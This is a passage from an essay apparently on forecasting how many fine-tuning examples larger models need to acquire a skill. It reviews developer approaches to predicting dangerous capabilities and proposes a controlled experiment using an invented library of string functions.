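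Whether fine-tuning elicits a skill or teaches it therefore matters even for a model that already exists. A better method might reduce the cost of eliciting a latent skill to almost nothing, but an attacker using any method must still supply the many facts that the model lacks and can't infer. The difference is particularly important for models with public weights, because the developer can't withdraw them when someone finds a better method.

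The sceptic's position is weaker for future models. Two skills might each need 8,000, then 4,000, then 2,000 examples as models grow. One requires a long list of facts, and larger models gradually know more of them. For the other, the models are missing only one convention, which the next model's training data happens to explain. The example counts so far are identical, so nobody can tell from them which skill will need 500 examples and which will need 10.

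A forecaster could allow for costs falling far below trend without knowing why they do, by counting how often it has happened across many skills. If it happened to one skill in five when models became four times larger, the forecaster could give the next skill a 20% chance of such a drop. Knowing the cause would then help only if it showed which skills were likely to see one. Suppose tests of each skill's separate parts could identify one-fifth of the skills as having a 60% chance of a drop, and the rest as having a 10% chance. The overall rate would still be 20%, but the forecaster would know which skills were more likely to become much cheaper than their trends predict.

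Some pretraining research suggests that looking beyond performance can help with forecasting. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) compares signals that might predict when a model will acquire a capability during training, and reports that only a precursor in the model's circuits gave early warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes internal signals that help forecast the results of fine-tuning. These results make it plausible that knowing the cause of a cost trend would help in extending it, but this is untested because neither result concerns the number of examples a larger model will need.

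### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

AI developers face the same problem when they try to predict which future models will be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual approach as testing for precursor capabilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks them, the developer assumes a somewhat larger model will still be safe.

According to Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), this works only if the dangerous capability requires the precursors and the gap in training compute between them is large enough for testers to notice the precursors in time. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify either assumption. A model might go from having few of the precursors to having all of them over a small increase in scale, for example because they all depend on the same underlying factor. A better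 elicitation method could also improve the precursors and the dangerous capability at the same time, leaving no warning period.

Their argument applies to cost trends too, but it doesn't make precursor tests useless. In the 100-part example, a model that has 99 parts still needs 100 random examples, so the number of examples it needs is a poor indicator of how close it is to having the whole skill. Separate tests of the parts would show that only one was missing, provided the testers had listed the right parts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might pick up a missing part from its prompt and then complete the skill without fine-tuning.

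Google DeepMind is more optimistic that progress will be smooth. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as compute and other inputs increase. It cites, among other evidence, a study that predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Google DeepMind accepts that individual tasks are less predictable, but found only a few cases where performance went from chance to above 90%. In the two examples it gives, training compute had grown about tenfold or more.

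This is good evidence against frequent large jumps in general ability, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning costs, which concern one skill at a time. The plan also acknowledges that many of the studies changed the model's size but kept the scaffolding fixed, and that including better scaffolding or post-training might reveal larger jumps. It describes threshold effects, such as reasoning techniques that help only once a model is large enough, as the best argument for future jumps, though it predicts that their impact will be small.

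*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead suggests a regression that uses a new model's public benchmark scores to predict how much it would help people do harm. Testers would run slow and expensive human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted harm passed a threshold. This would save a lot of time when a new model is similar to earlier ones. But if the model has just acquired the last part of a dangerous skill, its benchmark scores may hardly change. The prediction would then stay below the threshold, and only a spot check would catch the error.

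A sample safety framework on the website of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, commits a developer to creating scaling laws for the compute at which its models would cross certain thresholds. The funder Open Philanthropy is more cautious, noting that researchers don't yet understand the way many capabilities scale or how capabilities relate to each other.

### A test on harmless skills

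Researchers could test whether knowing the cause improves forecasts by using small open models and an invented skill. They could make up a library of 100 functions that transform strings of letters, with arbitrary names and effects, and have the models predict the output of programs that chain three of these functions. Because the library is new, the researchers would know exactly what each model had learned about it in pretraining.

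They would pretrain several series of models, each with a range of sizes, on text that differs only in what it contains about the library. The table shows the predictions for the four cases and for a further series in which larger models learn more of the parts.

| What the pretraining text contains | After fine-tuning, can the model use functions missing from the fine-tuning data? | Expected cost as models grow |
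|---|---|---|
| All the functions and many chains, in a format unlike the test | Yes | Near the floor once models have learned the skill |
| All the functions, but no chains | Yes, once it learns to chain | Falls steeply as single functions become reliable, then flattens |
| All the functions and many chains, but the test runs programs in reverse order | Yes, once it learns the new order | Levels off at a few examples |
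| Nothing about the library | No | Stays high, because the examples must supply every function |
| Many chains of other functions, and descriptions of all 100 functions, some very rare | Only those it learned in pretraining | Falls as larger models learn more functions, and may drop when they learn the last ones |

The test on missing functions works like Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. It can't distinguish a model that already had the skill from one that lacked only the new running order, because both know the functions. To separate the two cases, researchers could fine-tune on single functions, which contain no information about the order. That might bring out a latent skill, but it couldn't teach the model to run programs in reverse.

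Researchers should also fine-tune some models on shuffled answers. If those models still improve, the improvement must come from something other than the skill, such as learning the answer format or the most common answers. Snell and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6% on the test. In a model that otherwise scores near zero, a gain of that size could be mistaken for the first sign of the skill.

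For every model, the researchers should record the score at many training set sizes, from one example to thousands, as well as the number of examples needed to reach a target score. A single target can make a gradual change look sudden. If a task has five steps and counts as correct only when all five succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 85% to 89% raises the score from 44% to 56%, which crosses a 50% target. Google DeepMind's plan cites research that attributes most reported jumps to such all-or-nothing scoring. But Snell and colleagues still saw skills emerge on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the probability of the correct answer, so smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump.

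Saving checkpoints during pretraining would show when each function becomes usable and whether the cost drops at the same time. Researchers should repeat the runs from different random starting points, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that capabilities usually emerge at similar stages but that some runs differ substantially. They also need runs in which the skill can't emerge, which *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* creates by removing the necessary data or changing the architecture. Any warning in such a run is a false alarm, so researchers can use these runs to measure their method's false alarm rate.

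The smaller models need the most careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues chose pretraining settings at random, 7.9% of them came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one good setting is therefore about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. More tries are practical at small sizes, since pretraining one model with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as pretraining 1,024 models with 34 million.

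The researchers would hold back the largest model in each series and ask two teams to predict its cost. One team would see only the costs for the smaller models. The other would also see how well those models handled each function and each step, and what the pretraining text contained. Both would commit to their predictions before anyone fine-tuned the largest model. If the second team did no better, the sceptic would be right that the cost history is enough. The second team's advantage should be greatest in the last series, where nobody decides in advance which model will learn the last function.

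Researchers have already tried most of these steps separately.

| Step | Who has tried something similar |
|---|---|
| Withhold knowledge from pretraining | O'Brien and colleagues; Rathi and Radford |
| Teach a relevant skill beforehand | *Bits That Count* |
| Shuffle the answers | *Bits That Count* |
| Test content missing from the fine-tuning data | Deeb and Roger; Gekhman and colleagues |
| Record whole cost–performance curves | Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in bits; Je and Raffel, in examples; *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, in trained parameters |
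| Follow pretraining checkpoints | Snell and colleagues |
| Keep the largest models back to test a forecast | Snell and colleagues, for emergence; Lourie and colleagues, for pretraining loss |

None of these studies combines all the steps or compares forecasts of fine-tuning cost made with and without knowledge of what the smaller models lack. The filtering and held-out tests also dealt mainly with facts, whereas the proposed test includes a procedure for combining facts.

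Even if the second team gets a good result, its method would be harder to use on real skills. The researchers know every part of the skill in this test because they invented it. Nobody has a complete list of parts for a real skill such as finding software vulnerabilities, and a forecaster who leaves out the part that matters could be as wrong as someone who only extends the trend.
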